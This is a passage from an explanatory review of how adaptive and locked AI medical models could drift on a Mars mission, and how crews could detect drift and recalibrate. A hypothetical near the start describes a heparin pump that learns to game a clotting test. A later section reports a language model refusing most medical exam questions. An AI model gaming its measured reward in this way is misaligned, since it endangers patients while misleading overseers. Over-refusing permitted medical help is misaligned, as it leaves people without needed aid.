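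Software that learns which treatments work, rather than only predicting risks, could also go wrong by optimizing a measurement that stands in for health. In a thought experiment, Challen and colleagues describe a pump that learns to dose heparin, a blood thinner, and is rewarded for good results on a clotting test. It might learn to give a burst of the drug just before each test and leave the patient's clotting poorly controlled the rest of the time. A crew that saw only the test results would have no reason to suspect a problem.

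### Forgetting diseases the crew does not have

A model could still get worse with accurate labels, because most of them would record a healthy crew. A neural network uses many of the same weights to recognise different conditions, and each update adjusts those weights to reduce errors on the new data. If the new data contain no cases of appendicitis, nothing in the update protects the weights that help recognise it. Guan and colleagues warn that a model can forget rare conditions and small groups of patients in this way, and may then fail on future patients who resemble the forgotten ones.

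Simple statistical software can also lose what it learned from its original data if it counts repeated readings as new patients. Suppose the original data contain 1,000 patients, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Four crew members then take daily readings for 900 days, and none of them develops it. If the software treats the 3,600 readings as 3,600 new patients, the disease rate falls from 1% to 0.22%. Adjusting the model's intercept to match would reduce a 10% risk to 2.3%. Counting four new patients instead would leave the disease rate at 1.0%, which reflects the evidence from four healthy people much better.

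*Advancing spacecraft health monitoring and control with AI through continual learning* (De Canio, Semola and De Caro, 2025) compared three ways of updating neural networks that forecast measurements from a European Space Agency satellite. Each month, one network learned only from that month's data, another learned from all the data so far, and a third used "replay", which mixes the current month's data with a small random selection of older data.

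| Data used for each update | Error, group of 5 channels | Error, 42-channel subsystem | Error, 56 target channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current month only | 0.39 | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| All data so far | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Current month plus replay | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better. Replay did about as well as keeping everything and needed roughly 72% less memory. Each test used the last week of a month's ordinary data, so the experiment does not directly measure whether a network can still recognise a rare fault. De Canio and colleagues also did not compare the updated networks with one left unchanged. Still, the gap in error between learning from recent data alone and adding some older data is large.

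For a medical model, replay would mean keeping old hospital cases of each dangerous disease and including them in every update. MEDEA's designer hoped to avoid depending on old data, but the satellite results suggest that keeping some could be worthwhile.

### A baseline that follows the patient into illness

As with the pulse alarm described earlier, a personal baseline can absorb a slow disease even if the record contains no diagnosis. Suppose an alarm sounds when a crew member's resting heart rate is 5 beats per minute above her baseline. Each day the software moves the baseline 5% of the way towards her latest reading. She then develops an illness that raises her heart rate by 0.1 beats per minute every day. The gap between her heart rate and the baseline follows a simple rule:

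tomorrow's gap = 0.95 × today's gap + 0.1

The gap stops growing at 2 beats, when the daily correction (0.05 × 2) equals the daily rise (0.1). After 100 days her heart rate is 10 beats higher than before, but the baseline has risen by 8 and the alarm has not sounded. It won't sound however long the illness lasts, unless her heart rate starts rising by more than 0.25 beats a day.

A slower baseline would catch the illness but would sometimes be a nuisance. Suppose another crew member's heart rate jumps by 8 beats for a harmless reason, such as a new medicine, and stays there. The table shows how the same 5-beat alarm would respond to both crew members.

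| Daily movement of the baseline | Alarm for the slow illness | False alarm after the harmless jump |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 50 | Never stops |
| 1% of the gap | Day 69 | 47 days |
| 2% of the gap | Never | 24 days |
| 5% of the gap | Never | 10 days |

These figures are calculated, not measured in patients, and real heart rates vary from day to day. The trade-off would remain with noisier data, because heart rate alone is not enough to show whether a change is harmless. The software could keep two baselines, one that moves and one fixed before launch. A large difference between them would prompt the crew to look for a cause, and only the crew or a doctor could reset the fixed one. This would have caught the slow illness on day 50, but someone would also have had to explain the harmless jump once.

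### Small losses that add up

Engineers could test every update before the crew uses it and still end up with a worse model. Suppose the launch version detects 90% of cases of a disease, and engineers accept any update whose detection rate is at most 2 percentage points below that of the version it replaces. If ten updates in a row each lower the rate by 1 point, all ten pass, and the model ends up detecting 80% of cases and missing twice as many as it did at launch.

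Feng and colleagues have studied this problem in medical software under the name "bio-creep". The term comes from drug testing, where a new drug may be approved because it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, the standard can fall slightly with every approval.

Comparing each update with the launch version would stop the chain at the third update, which would be 3 points worse. But this works only if the test can measure such small differences. With 100 reference cases of the disease, a 1-point fall is one more missed case, which could easily be chance. To detect a 1-point fall from 90% reliably, engineers would need roughly 15,000 cases for each version if they tested the versions on different patients. Testing both on the same patients would take fewer cases, but probably still more than anyone has for a rare disease.

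If some updates improve a model and others harm it, the changes may largely cancel out. The danger is greater when something pushes every update in the same direction. For example, a model that keeps learning from its own false alarms, as in the simulation by Adam and colleagues, can get a little worse each time for the same reason.

### Assistants whose weights stay fixed

Language-model assistants such as the one NASA is testing probably won't retrain themselves during a flight, but their answers can still change.

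The patient's history could become a form of self-labelling if the assistant treats its own notes as new evidence. Suppose a crew member has a 10% chance of a kidney stone, and a pain in her side multiplies the odds by four, raising the chance to 31%. The assistant writes "possible kidney stone" in her file. A week later she asks about the same pain, and the assistant reads its own note. If it gives the note as much weight as the original symptom, it multiplies the odds by four again and puts the chance at 64% without any new evidence. The note would be less dangerous if it recorded that the assistant was its source and that no scan had confirmed the stone.

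Replacing the model can cause larger changes. Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025), in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, gave multiple-choice medical questions to 18 language models. The October version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 75.2% overall, up from 69.7% for the July version. But the score on emergency cases fell from 94.6% to 90.7%, or about 18 more wrong answers out of 464. That drop is a little over two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. A team that looked only at the overall score would have installed the new version, even though a crew far from help might care most about emergencies.

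Meta's Llama models changed more dramatically. On a Swedish exam for doctors, the smallest Llama 3 model scored 42% and its successor, Llama 3.1, scored 6%. The newer model may not have lost its medical knowledge, because it refused to answer 74% of the questions and told the user to see a medical professional. That is sensible advice on Earth, but it would be useless to a crew on the way to Mars. The larger Llama 3.1 model did better than its predecessor on general medicine but worse on emergencies, and some of its answers were gibberish. Nelson and colleagues listed the Llama 3.1 family for the 2025 test of NASA's assistant, although their test was very different.

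Moëll and colleagues also let a model look up medical texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 52% of the exam questions correctly on its own and 66% with the texts, although its weights were the same both times. This is encouraging for an assistant that consults a medical reference service, but it also means that an outdated or badly chosen document could change many answers. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and exam questions are much more clear-cut than a real crew member's illness. The results are therefore better evidence of how much replacing a model can change than of how well today's models would perform.

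The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, a legal analysis that reports no measurements of its own, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) explain that a doctor who asks a model to look for lung cancer may get a different answer from one who asks it to rule out a lung abscess. If a crew gradually changed how it phrased its questions during a long flight, the advice could change even if no part of the software were updated.

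### The case for adapting anyway

Despite these problems, models may need to keep learning after launch, because a locked model can't adjust to a changing body. In the earlier kidney example, the software missed a crew member's kidney disease because it still used his prelaunch muscle mass. *Safe AI for health and beyond (2023)* argues for a "Learning Machine" that monitors its incoming data and updates the model as they change, because a model built on old records risks becoming obsolete. Kopanitsa similarly argues that the conditions under which researchers validate a model rarely last once hospitals start using it.

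There is some direct evidence that updating can work when the new labels are trustworthy. Adam and colleagues compared two versions of a random forest on intensive-care records up to 2019. They trained one on patients from 1996 and 1997 and left it unchanged, and they updated the other every year. When the recorded outcomes were correct, the updated version had a much higher AUC. When the model's false alarms contaminated the records, the unchanged version did better.

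Even the favourable result is hard to apply to a crew. The updated model learned from about two decades of additional patients, so it may have improved partly because it had more data, not just because it kept up with changes. A ship would not have thousands of patients to learn from, and often would not have reliable diagnoses. Guan and colleagues cite another study in which models trained on recent hospital records outperformed those trained on older ones, but that study has the same limitation.

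Some of the proposed safeguards also conflict with one another. Adam and colleagues found that the best practical way to limit the feedback loop was to leave every patient the model had flagged out of the next update. A hospital would still have plenty of other patients, but on a ship this would remove nearly all the illness from the data. The model would then learn mostly from healthy readings and be more likely to lose its ability to recognize disease. Vaid and colleagues warn that leaving out treated patients makes rare outcomes even rarer in the data. Their alternative is to give the model information on which patients were treated because of a prediction, but in their simulations the models relied too heavily on this information and did worse on new patients.

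Other precautions would burden a crew less. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording when someone acts on a prediction, which would at least let doctors on Earth separate treated from untreated cases later. *MLHOps (2023)*, a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, advises developers to consider the model's complexity and choose the alarm threshold carefully, since both affect how much errors grow with retraining. Guan and colleagues suggest freezing the most important parts of a model during an update. Moëll and colleagues expect that hospitals will need to run a benchmark before replacing a language model, and their results suggest scoring emergencies separately. Engineers could also let the software adjust only its calibration, using methods with statistical guarantees.

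In some cases, the crew could update a measurement instead of the model. In the kidney example, they could measure how much creatinine the man's muscles now produced, for instance from a full day's urine, and enter that figure into the same locked formula. The formula would then return his true filtration rate without the software learning from its own predictions. This works only when someone knows what has changed and can measure it. For changes nobody anticipated, the crew would still have to choose between a locked model that may be out of date and a model that keeps learning but may have learned the wrong thing.

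## Can drift be detected with a crew of four?

Either kind of model would be easier for a crew to accept if they could tell when it had gone wrong. Comparing the number of illnesses with the model's predictions would not work well as a check, because four people do not fall ill often enough.

Suppose a model gives each crew member a 5% risk every month of some common complaint, such as a rash that needs treatment. Four people on a 30-month mission make up 120 person-months, so the model expects 6 cases. Even if its risks are exactly right, chance will produce more cases on some missions and fewer on others. The usual approximation for this variation is

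SE(ln O/E) = √((1 − φ)/(nφ))

Here n is the number of predictions (120), φ is the proportion followed by the event (0.05), and SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error. The formula uses the logarithm of O/E because ratios of 2 and ½ are equally far from the ideal ratio of 1 on that scale. The standard error is 0.40, which gives a 95% interval for O/E of about 0.46 to 2.2. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore appear to predict twice as many cases as occur, or half as many.

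The formula is rough when there are so few events. An exact binomial calculation gives a count between 2 and 11 cases on about 97% of missions. If flight surgeons treated 12 or more cases as a warning, they would get the warning on only about 54% of missions where the true risk had doubled on launch day, and on about 19% where it doubled halfway through. These figures assume that cases are independent, but one crew member with sensitive skin could account for most of the rashes, which would make the count even harder to interpret.

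Six events are far fewer than the rule of thumb of 100 to 200. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman reached a similar range in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (2015) after testing six published models on samples of different sizes. At 6 events per mission, 100 events would take about 17 missions. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a suggestion of more than 250 events to detect small but important errors, which would take about 42 missions. However, it found sample sizes based on simulation more reliable than such rules of thumb.

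Even a sample of 100 patients can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, a guide to choosing sample sizes, shows 100 calibration curves for a COVID-19 model, each from 100 simulated patients, about 43 of whom got worse. The curves scatter widely, even though the simulation assumed perfect calibration.

Serious illnesses are rarer still. If a condition affects 1% of people a year, a crew of four would expect 0.1 cases in 30 months, so collecting 100 cases would take 1,000 missions.

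### Following calibration case by case

Hospitals can update their estimate of a model's calibration after every patient. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes a system based on a "dynamic calibration curve", which estimates the actual risk corresponding to each predicted risk. When a new outcome arrives, the software moves the curve slightly towards it. A second program measures the gap between the curve and the model's predictions over a variable-length window of recent cases, which can grow while the gap stays stable. When recent cases show a larger gap than chance would explain, the program raises an alarm and identifies recent data that engineers could use to update the model.

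The system detected drift accurately in simulations and case studies. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes it as limited to logistic regression, but *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (Davis, 2019) presents the methods as suitable for both regression and machine learning models. A ship could therefore, in principle, use them with either.

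The main difficulty is that a crew of four generates few cases. A short window responds quickly to a change but contains too few patients for a reliable estimate, while a long one responds slowly. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients in hospital with COVID-19, settled on a window of 2,000 patients. A crew of four with one prediction each per month would need almost 42 years to fill it.

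*A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a simpler monitor. It groups patients by predicted risk and keeps four running totals for each group: observed events, expected events, the variance expected from chance, and the number of patients. With ten groups, the ship could send Earth the whole record in 40 numbers. In a simulation, the test detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. But the totals accumulate from the day of deployment, so a long accurate period can mask a recent change. Restarting them each month avoids this, but leaves only four predictions to test each month.

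### A chart that accumulates evidence

Franck and colleagues adapted a method from factory quality control called a CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum. It can respond before enough cases have accumulated for a full calibration curve. Engineers first choose an error worth finding, such as a doubling of the odds. After each outcome, the chart updates a score:

new score = max(0, old score + W)

Each outcome adds W to the score, and the chart signals when the score crosses a limit. W is the logarithm of the ratio between the outcome's probability if the model has the chosen error and its probability if the model is still calibrated. If the chosen error is a doubling of the odds, a predicted risk of 5% means a real risk of 9.5%. An illness then adds ln(0.095/0.05), or about 0.64, and a month without one subtracts about 0.05, so roughly 13 healthy person-months cancel one illness.

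In the simulation by Franck and colleagues, the chart took an average of about 37 predictions to signal that the odds had doubled, and it gave a false alarm about every 234 predictions when nothing had changed. The simulated predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half were followed by the event. If each crew member instead had a steady 5% monthly risk, a chart with a similar false-alarm rate would need a little over 50 predictions on average to detect the same change. That is about 13 months for a crew of four, and about four missions in ten would have a false alarm. A limit strict enough to reduce this to one mission in twenty would make the average delay longer than the flight.

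The chart is practical for software from a private supplier because it needs only predictions and outcomes, not access to the model's workings. Franck and colleagues tested it on an image classifier that had learned to separate vehicles from animals without seeing planes or birds. The chart gave no signal over 8,000 familiar images, then signalled after 47 images of planes and birds. An astronaut's altered eye might be just as unfamiliar to a medical model, but a crew of four has far fewer than 47 eyes to examine.

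### Late and missing outcomes

All these methods require the confirmed outcome of each case, which engineers call its label. The wait for that outcome is the label delay. If a model predicts events over the next 90 days, as the veterans' model does, nobody can label a patient event-free until the 90 days have passed. If such a model changed at month 12 of a Mars mission, a three-month label delay and the chart's average delay of 13 months would put the alarm at month 28, when the crew is almost home.

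Some cases will never get a label, as Fincke's suggests. If the crew could confirm only two outcomes in three, collecting 50 labels would take about 19 months instead of 12 or 13. The missing third might include the hardest cases, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Sending samples to Earth would not help, because they would arrive only when the crew did.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues point out in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) that automated labels can drift too. Software that extracts diagnoses from doctors' notes may become less accurate when the patients or the notes change. A monitor that relied on those labels could miss a fault in the medical model or report one that did not exist.

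### Frequent checks and false alarms

Checking more often does not make up for a lack of cases, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. In simulations in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, acting on the first alarm in ten checks at the 5% level raised the false-alarm rate to 21%. Using a 0.5% level for each check reduced the rate to 3%, but a stricter test also needs stronger evidence to detect real drift.

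*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes a monitor that can run after every case without this problem. It works best for predictions of a measured quantity. Suppose a model expects a crew member's pulse tomorrow to be 60, with a standard deviation of 5, and the actual reading is 70, which is at about the 98th percentile of the prediction. The monitor records this percentile for each case and checks whether the pattern of percentiles changes. It treats each one as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 5%. Setting the alarm at 20 therefore limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, however long the monitor runs.

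This protection slows detection. Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. When the change affected only some kinds of input, the monitor detected it in 96.2% of runs, but after an average of 1,919 cases. A long stable period before the change also slows detection, and the evidence fades as the new pattern becomes part of the monitor's history.

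The monitor also detects only changes in calibration. If a model overestimates every risk by the same amount from launch onwards, the percentiles keep a steady pattern and the monitor raises no alarm. This is a serious gap for a Mars crew, whose model may already be badly miscalibrated at launch.

Setting an alarm's limit is difficult even with plenty of data. *KAISEN* (2026) compared three limits on 48 runs with clinical risk models, 16 in each of three cohorts. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The paper recommends no default limit and advises setting one with stable data from the population where the model will be used. A first Mars crew has no such data before launch, so its limit would have to come from another group's data. The results from the three cohorts suggest that such a limit could cause false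 alarms or miss real changes.

### Changes in the readings

A monitor can avoid label delay by checking the model's inputs instead of its accuracy. Kore and colleagues did this with 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and during the arrival of COVID-19. One program compressed each image into a short list of numbers, and another recorded the disease model's outputs. A statistical test then compared recent images with older ones.

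The combined test detected the first COVID-19 wave, though with a delay. The disease model's average AUC barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only this figure would have missed the shift.

One reason is that the figure was an average across 14 conditions. If the AUC for one of them fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.01. Kore and colleagues found that scores for individual diseases were more sensitive than the average. A shift in the data may also leave performance unharmed. For example, a model that works equally well for men and women will keep its AUC if the proportion of men rises.

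Sample size strongly affected whether the test detected a shift. The researchers increased the share of male patients in steps and compared groups of images from before and after the change. With 500 images per group, the test never detected the shift. With 4,000, it did so once the increase reached 40%. At that size, it also detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only once it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference between the age groups.

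Weekly scans of a crew of four would produce about 520 images in 30 months, all of the same four people. Comparing them with hospital images would be pointless, because a test with enough images would detect real differences between astronauts and hospital patients. Comparing the crew's later scans with their earlier ones makes more sense. This could reveal a change, but the crew would not know whether it came from their bodies, the instrument or the way they held it.

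A harmless change can also set off a drift alarm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and compared groups of 200 images. A monitor of the model's internal representation, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, while a monitor of the outputs did so for 52%. The researchers then changed the internal numbers in six ways that left every output the same, and the first monitor raised an alarm all six times.

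The image tests were artificial, and neither disease model reached the study's minimum AUC of 0.75, so the exact alarm rates may not apply to better models. But the six harmless alarms follow from the mathematics, and any monitor that tracks a model's internal numbers could produce them.

If each false alarm led to a blood test, a crew would lose test kits as well as time. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) simulated a monitor that checks more outcomes when the inputs look unusual. After a harmless but lasting shift, it kept checking almost every case. Weightlessness is a lasting shift, so a ship's monitor could keep testing healthy people until the kits ran out. A revised version accepted the new inputs as normal once it had enough evidence that the risk of error was low, and eventually checked fewer than 1% of cases. But it reached that rate in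 simulations of hundreds of thousands of cases. A crew of four would produce far fewer, so it would spend most of the mission in the early phase, when checks are frequent.

### Estimating errors without diagnoses

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy before anyone knows the correct diagnoses. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, so if the model makes ten diagnoses with 90% confidence, about nine should be right. If its average confidence falls, its accuracy has probably fallen too. This works only if the model's confidence is still calibrated. After concept drift, the model could remain 90% confident but be right only six times in ten, and the method would miss the fault the crew is trying to find.

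Badea and colleagues compared several signals that don't require diagnoses. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted a worse Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. A crew could easily track this change, and a sudden rise while everyone was healthy would deserve attention. But with one prediction per person per week, it would take 50 weeks to collect the 200 cases used in each comparison. The best signal also depended on the kind of error, and one based on the model's internal representations was better at predicting a loss of AUC.

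The crew can also run two or more different models on the same patient. If one diagnoses appendicitis and another a kidney stone, at least one is probably wrong. If two models disagree in 30% of cases that each have a single correct diagnosis, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so the crew knows that at least one model is wrong at least 15% of the time, even without knowing which.

Agreement between models is much less informative than disagreement. Two models trained on Earth could both mistake an astronaut's swollen optic discs for a sign of raised pressure in the skull. Badea and colleagues include disagreement between models in their list of published ways to estimate performance, but warn that such signals can change when the error rate has not, or stay steady when it has. For a crew, disagreement is a poor measure of how often the models fail, and is most useful as a reason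 to look again at one patient.

### Cases and objects with known answers

A crew can test some parts of the system without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Before launch, engineers could store a set of reference cases on the ship and record the model's answer to each as a baseline. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar routine for hospitals. Staff would test a tool before using it on patients, record its baseline performance, monitor it regularly, and test it again after any change that could affect its output. The supplier would provide reference data and state how far the results may move before someone must act. Riskier tools would be checked more often.

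If a locked model always gives the same output for the same input, even one changed answer is evidence of a fault, such as a flipped bit or a faulty software update. A small set of test cases will reveal faults that affect most cases. If a fault changes only 1% of answers, a random set of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. A language model's answers vary between runs, so the crew would need to run each case several times and compare the share of correct answers with earlier results.

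Reference cases may be even more useful for an adaptive model. If the set includes 100 cases of appendicitis and the number detected falls from 90 to 70 after an update, the crew has strong evidence that the model has become worse at detecting appendicitis, even if none of them has ever had it. In an afternoon, they can test the model on more cases of serious illness than they will see on the whole mission. The set can lose its value if developers train the model on it, which is one reason to have outsiders withhold some of the cases from them.

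But rerunning a reference case set detects only changes in the model, not in the crew. In the earlier kidney example, the formula would have passed every rerun while overestimating the crew member's filtration rate. Reruns also don't test the instruments, because the cases are already digital files.

Test objects can fill part of that gap. A blood analyser is tested with a solution of known concentration. An ultrasound machine can be tested with a block of material containing targets at known depths, and a camera with a printed card. If an analyser's random error is 5%, the average of four readings has a standard error of 2.5%. Four test strips would therefore usually be enough to detect the expired reagent that made creatinine read 10% low, an error that patient outcomes might never have revealed.

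The solution can also deteriorate, so a crew would do better to store two batches separately. A good result also does not prove that the crew can get a clear image of a real eye or kidney, because an unsteady hand could blur the scan even when the machine works well.

Some checks need no extra materials. Vallée suggests using stable relationships between laboratory values to detect measurement errors. For example, haematocrit, the percentage of blood made up of red cells, is usually about three times the haemoglobin concentration in grams per decilitre. If an analyser reports a haemoglobin of 12 and a haematocrit of 45%, at least one figure is suspect. The check should still work when astronauts lose plasma in space, because the loss raises both values together. But some diseases change the relationship, and the check would miss an instrument fault that affects both values equally. The proposal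 is conceptual, and no trial has shown how many faults it would catch.

### More data from the same four people

A crew has few illnesses but can take many measurements. Suppose one astronaut's resting pulse varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 beats per minute. If the daily readings are independent, the difference between two 30-day averages has a standard error of about 1 beat, so a change of 3 beats would stand out. Two single readings would not reliably show that change, because their difference has a standard error of almost 6 beats.

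Real readings are rarely independent, since a poor night's sleep or a cold can affect several days. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further day, 30 readings carry about as much information about the average as 10 independent ones. The standard error rises to 1.8 beats, so a change of 3 beats could easily be due to chance. Averaging over more days reduces the error but delays detection. As with any personal baseline, the cause of a change is still unknown, although a test object could rule out a faulty sensor.

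The crew can obtain outcomes more often by having the model predict proxy outcomes that they can soon measure, such as tomorrow's pulse, hours of sleep, or next week's creatinine level. One next-day forecast per person per day would produce about 3,600 outcomes in 30 months, compared with 6 cases of the rash, and would shorten the label delay to a day.

This makes the statistical monitors much more practical. The forecast probability that tomorrow's pulse will be above 60 can be anywhere from 0 to 1, as in the simulation by Franck and colleagues. Their chart needed 37 outcomes on average, which would arrive in about nine days. The same limit would produce around 15 false alarms over the mission. A stricter limit that produced about one false alarm would still signal after roughly 100 forecasts, or less than a month. Even the 1,919 outcomes that Farran's monitor needed would arrive in 16 months.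 All these times would be longer if forecast errors on neighbouring days were related.

The weakness of proxy outcomes is that they may be only loosely related to the illness being diagnosed. A model could accurately forecast a healthy crew member's pulse and still misjudge the risk of sepsis, or its forecasts could drift without affecting its diagnoses. Proxy outcomes therefore work best when they test something the diagnosis depends on. Repeated errors in creatinine forecasts, for example, would be a good reason to check the kidney model, but errors in sleep forecasts probably would not.

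### Borrowing cases from other crews

Combining illnesses can also help. If a model covers many common complaints and predicts 60 cases in all, the 95% interval for O/E narrows from 0.46–2.2 to about 0.78–1.28. This could reveal a general tendency to overestimate risk, but it would give little information about sepsis, because rashes and colds would dominate the total and overestimates for one condition could offset underestimates for another.

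Space agencies could also pool results from several missions. Opportunities to leave for Mars come about every 26 months, so if one crew left each time, the seventeenth would depart almost 35 years after the first. By then engineers would have replaced the model many times, and the early results would come from software that no longer existed. They could still test new models on the old records if these included the original readings and reliable diagnoses.

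Isolated stations on Earth could supply cases sooner. Ten stations with 20 people each would provide 2,400 person-months in a year, or about 120 cases of a complaint with a 5% monthly risk. Winter crews in Antarctica are small, screened and far from hospitals, so they would test whether a model works for such people with limited equipment and little outside help. But they live in normal gravity, so a model could remain accurate at all ten stations and still misread an astronaut's blood count. The figures would also be comparable only if every station defined each illness the same way.

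Pooling can also hide a problem with one crew. A statistician would usually combine a new crew's result with the average from earlier crews, and give the new result the weight

τ²/(τ² + SE²)

where τ measures how much the true ln(O/E) varies between missions, and SE is the standard error of 0.40 from the rash example. Suppose earlier missions averaged an O/E of 1 and the new crew's ratio is 2. If τ is 0.2, the new result gets a weight of about 0.2 and the combined estimate is only 1.15. If τ is 0.5, the weight is about 0.6 and the estimate is 1.5. The same illnesses could therefore lead to quite different decisions about recalibration, and after two or three missions nobody would know τ well enough to choose between them.

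The table compares the methods for a crew of four.

| Method | Data needed | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic calibration curves and grouped tests | Hundreds or thousands of predictions with outcomes | Changes in how predicted risks match real ones | Most drift within one mission |
| CUSUM chart | Dozens of outcomes for varied predictions, more for rare events | The size and direction of error chosen in advance | Rare illnesses and cases without a diagnosis |
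| Farran's percentile monitor | Frequent measured outcomes, possibly thousands | Changes in calibration, with limited false alarms | Miscalibration that stays constant from launch |
| Tests on inputs | Hundreds or thousands of readings, no diagnoses | New patterns in bodies, images or instruments | Whether the change harms the advice |
| Label-free performance estimates | Many model outputs, no diagnoses | Shifts that also change the outputs | Confident errors |
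| Disagreement between models | At least two different models | Individual cases that need another look | Mistakes the models share |
| Reference case set | Stored cases with known answers | Corrupted software, harmful updates and forgetting | Changes in the crew or instruments |
| Test objects | Solutions, blocks or cards with known properties | Instrument faults | Changes in the body or model, and poor scanning technique |
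| Repeated measurements | Regular readings from each person | Changes from a person's own past | The cause of the change |
| Proxy outcomes | Forecasts the crew can soon check | Errors in predicting everyday measurements | Errors in diagnosing serious illness |
| Pooling | Comparable records from other missions or stations | Errors common to many crews | Problems specific to one crew or, in data from Earth, to weightlessness |

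## How and when should a model be recalibrated during a mission?

Suppose a model estimates that each of four crew members has a 10% risk each month of a headache bad enough to need medication. Over the first 15 months it predicts 6 cases, but 12 occur. If the estimates were right and the cases independent, 12 or more cases would occur on only about 1.5% of missions, so the flight surgeons conclude that something is probably wrong. They then have to decide how much of the model to change based on 12 cases.

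Options for recalibrating a model range from moving a threshold to retraining the whole model. Larger changes can correct more kinds of error, but they need more data, and a model changed using too little data can perform worse than before.

### From a new threshold to a new model

The least invasive option is to change the risk threshold at which the crew acts and leave the model as it is. In the sepsis example, where a predicted 10% meant a real risk of 6%, the crew could raise its treatment threshold from 8% to about 13%, because a predicted 13% corresponds to a real risk of 8%. The crew would then give the antibiotic to the same patients as if the model's intercept had been corrected. But the screen would still show the inflated risk, and every other decision based on it would need its own new threshold.

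Correcting the intercept a adjusts everyone's displayed risk by changing one number. For an uncommon event, engineers need roughly 100 occurrences to estimate that number to within 0.2 either way. After the crew's 12 headaches, the margin is about 0.6. An intercept correction also fails when the model overestimates some people's risk and underestimates others', because it moves all the risks in the same direction.

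Correcting the slope b as well can repair risks that are too extreme or not extreme enough if the data include people with a wide range of predicted risks, which a healthy crew may not provide. Correcting the slope also does not always help much. For the COVID-19 model in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, correcting the intercept alone worked almost as well as correcting both.

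Neither correction can change the importance of a single input. If swollen optic discs mean something different in space, engineers have to refit their coefficient, and perhaps others too. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, showed how refitting can go wrong. They tested a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm, on 278 men whose cancers had been found by screening. Indolent cancers made up 49% of the new cases, compared with 20% in the original data. The model's slope was almost perfect at 1.01, but its predictions were far too low (a = 2.58). When it predicted a 10% chance that a cancer was indolent, the actual chance was about 59%.

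Changing the intercept was therefore enough. Refitting all seven coefficients reduced the expected slope in new patients to 0.86, and refitting them on only the first 100 men reduced it to 0.76. The refitted model had learned chance patterns in the sample, which is called overfitting.

Retraining changes all of a model's parameters and sometimes its inputs. It can be the best choice when there is enough reliable data. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicts a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), using 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco hospital system. The locked model had an average AUC of 0.904, compared with 0.924 for a version repeatedly retrained on all past admissions. But the simulations by Vaid and colleagues showed that retraining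 can make a model worse when its own warnings have altered the records.

*Learning from drops*, a paper on AI in cancer tests that use blood and other body fluids, advises matching the size of the update to the problem. If a model still ranks patients well but its risk estimates are systematically wrong, adjusting one or two numbers may be enough. If the links between inputs and outcomes have changed, engineers may have to refit some or all of the model's coefficients. On a spacecraft, this second problem is likely, but the data needed to fix it are missing.

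### Tests that choose the smallest sufficient update

Vergouwe and colleagues designed the closed testing procedure to stop analysts from refitting a model more than the data justify. The analyst compares a fully refitted model with three simpler ones in order: the original model, the original with a new intercept, and the original with a new intercept and slope. The analyst adopts the first of these that does not fit the new outcomes significantly worse than the refitted model. If all three fit significantly worse, the analyst adopts the refitted model.

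For the prostate model, the procedure selected the new intercept. For a model predicting death after brain injury, tested on 822 patients, it selected a full refit, although in most smaller samples it kept the original model or changed two numbers. The results for a model predicting serious infection in feverish children are more worrying, because in small samples the procedure kept the original model 65% of the time but went straight to refitting all the coefficients 30% of the time. In simulations where no update was needed, the procedure still updated the model 5 to 8% of the time.

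With very few cases, closed testing can also miss a simple error because of the order in which it compares models. Suppose the headache model has seven predictors, and a new intercept alone improves the likelihood ratio statistic, the usual measure of fit, by 5.3. That is above the threshold of 3.8 for one new number. But closed testing starts with the refitted model, which has eight new numbers and must improve the fit by 15.5. If only the average risk is wrong, refitting the other seven numbers would add about 7 by chance, for a total of about 12. Closed testing would therefore keep the original model about four times in five, while an analyst who tested only the intercept would change it.

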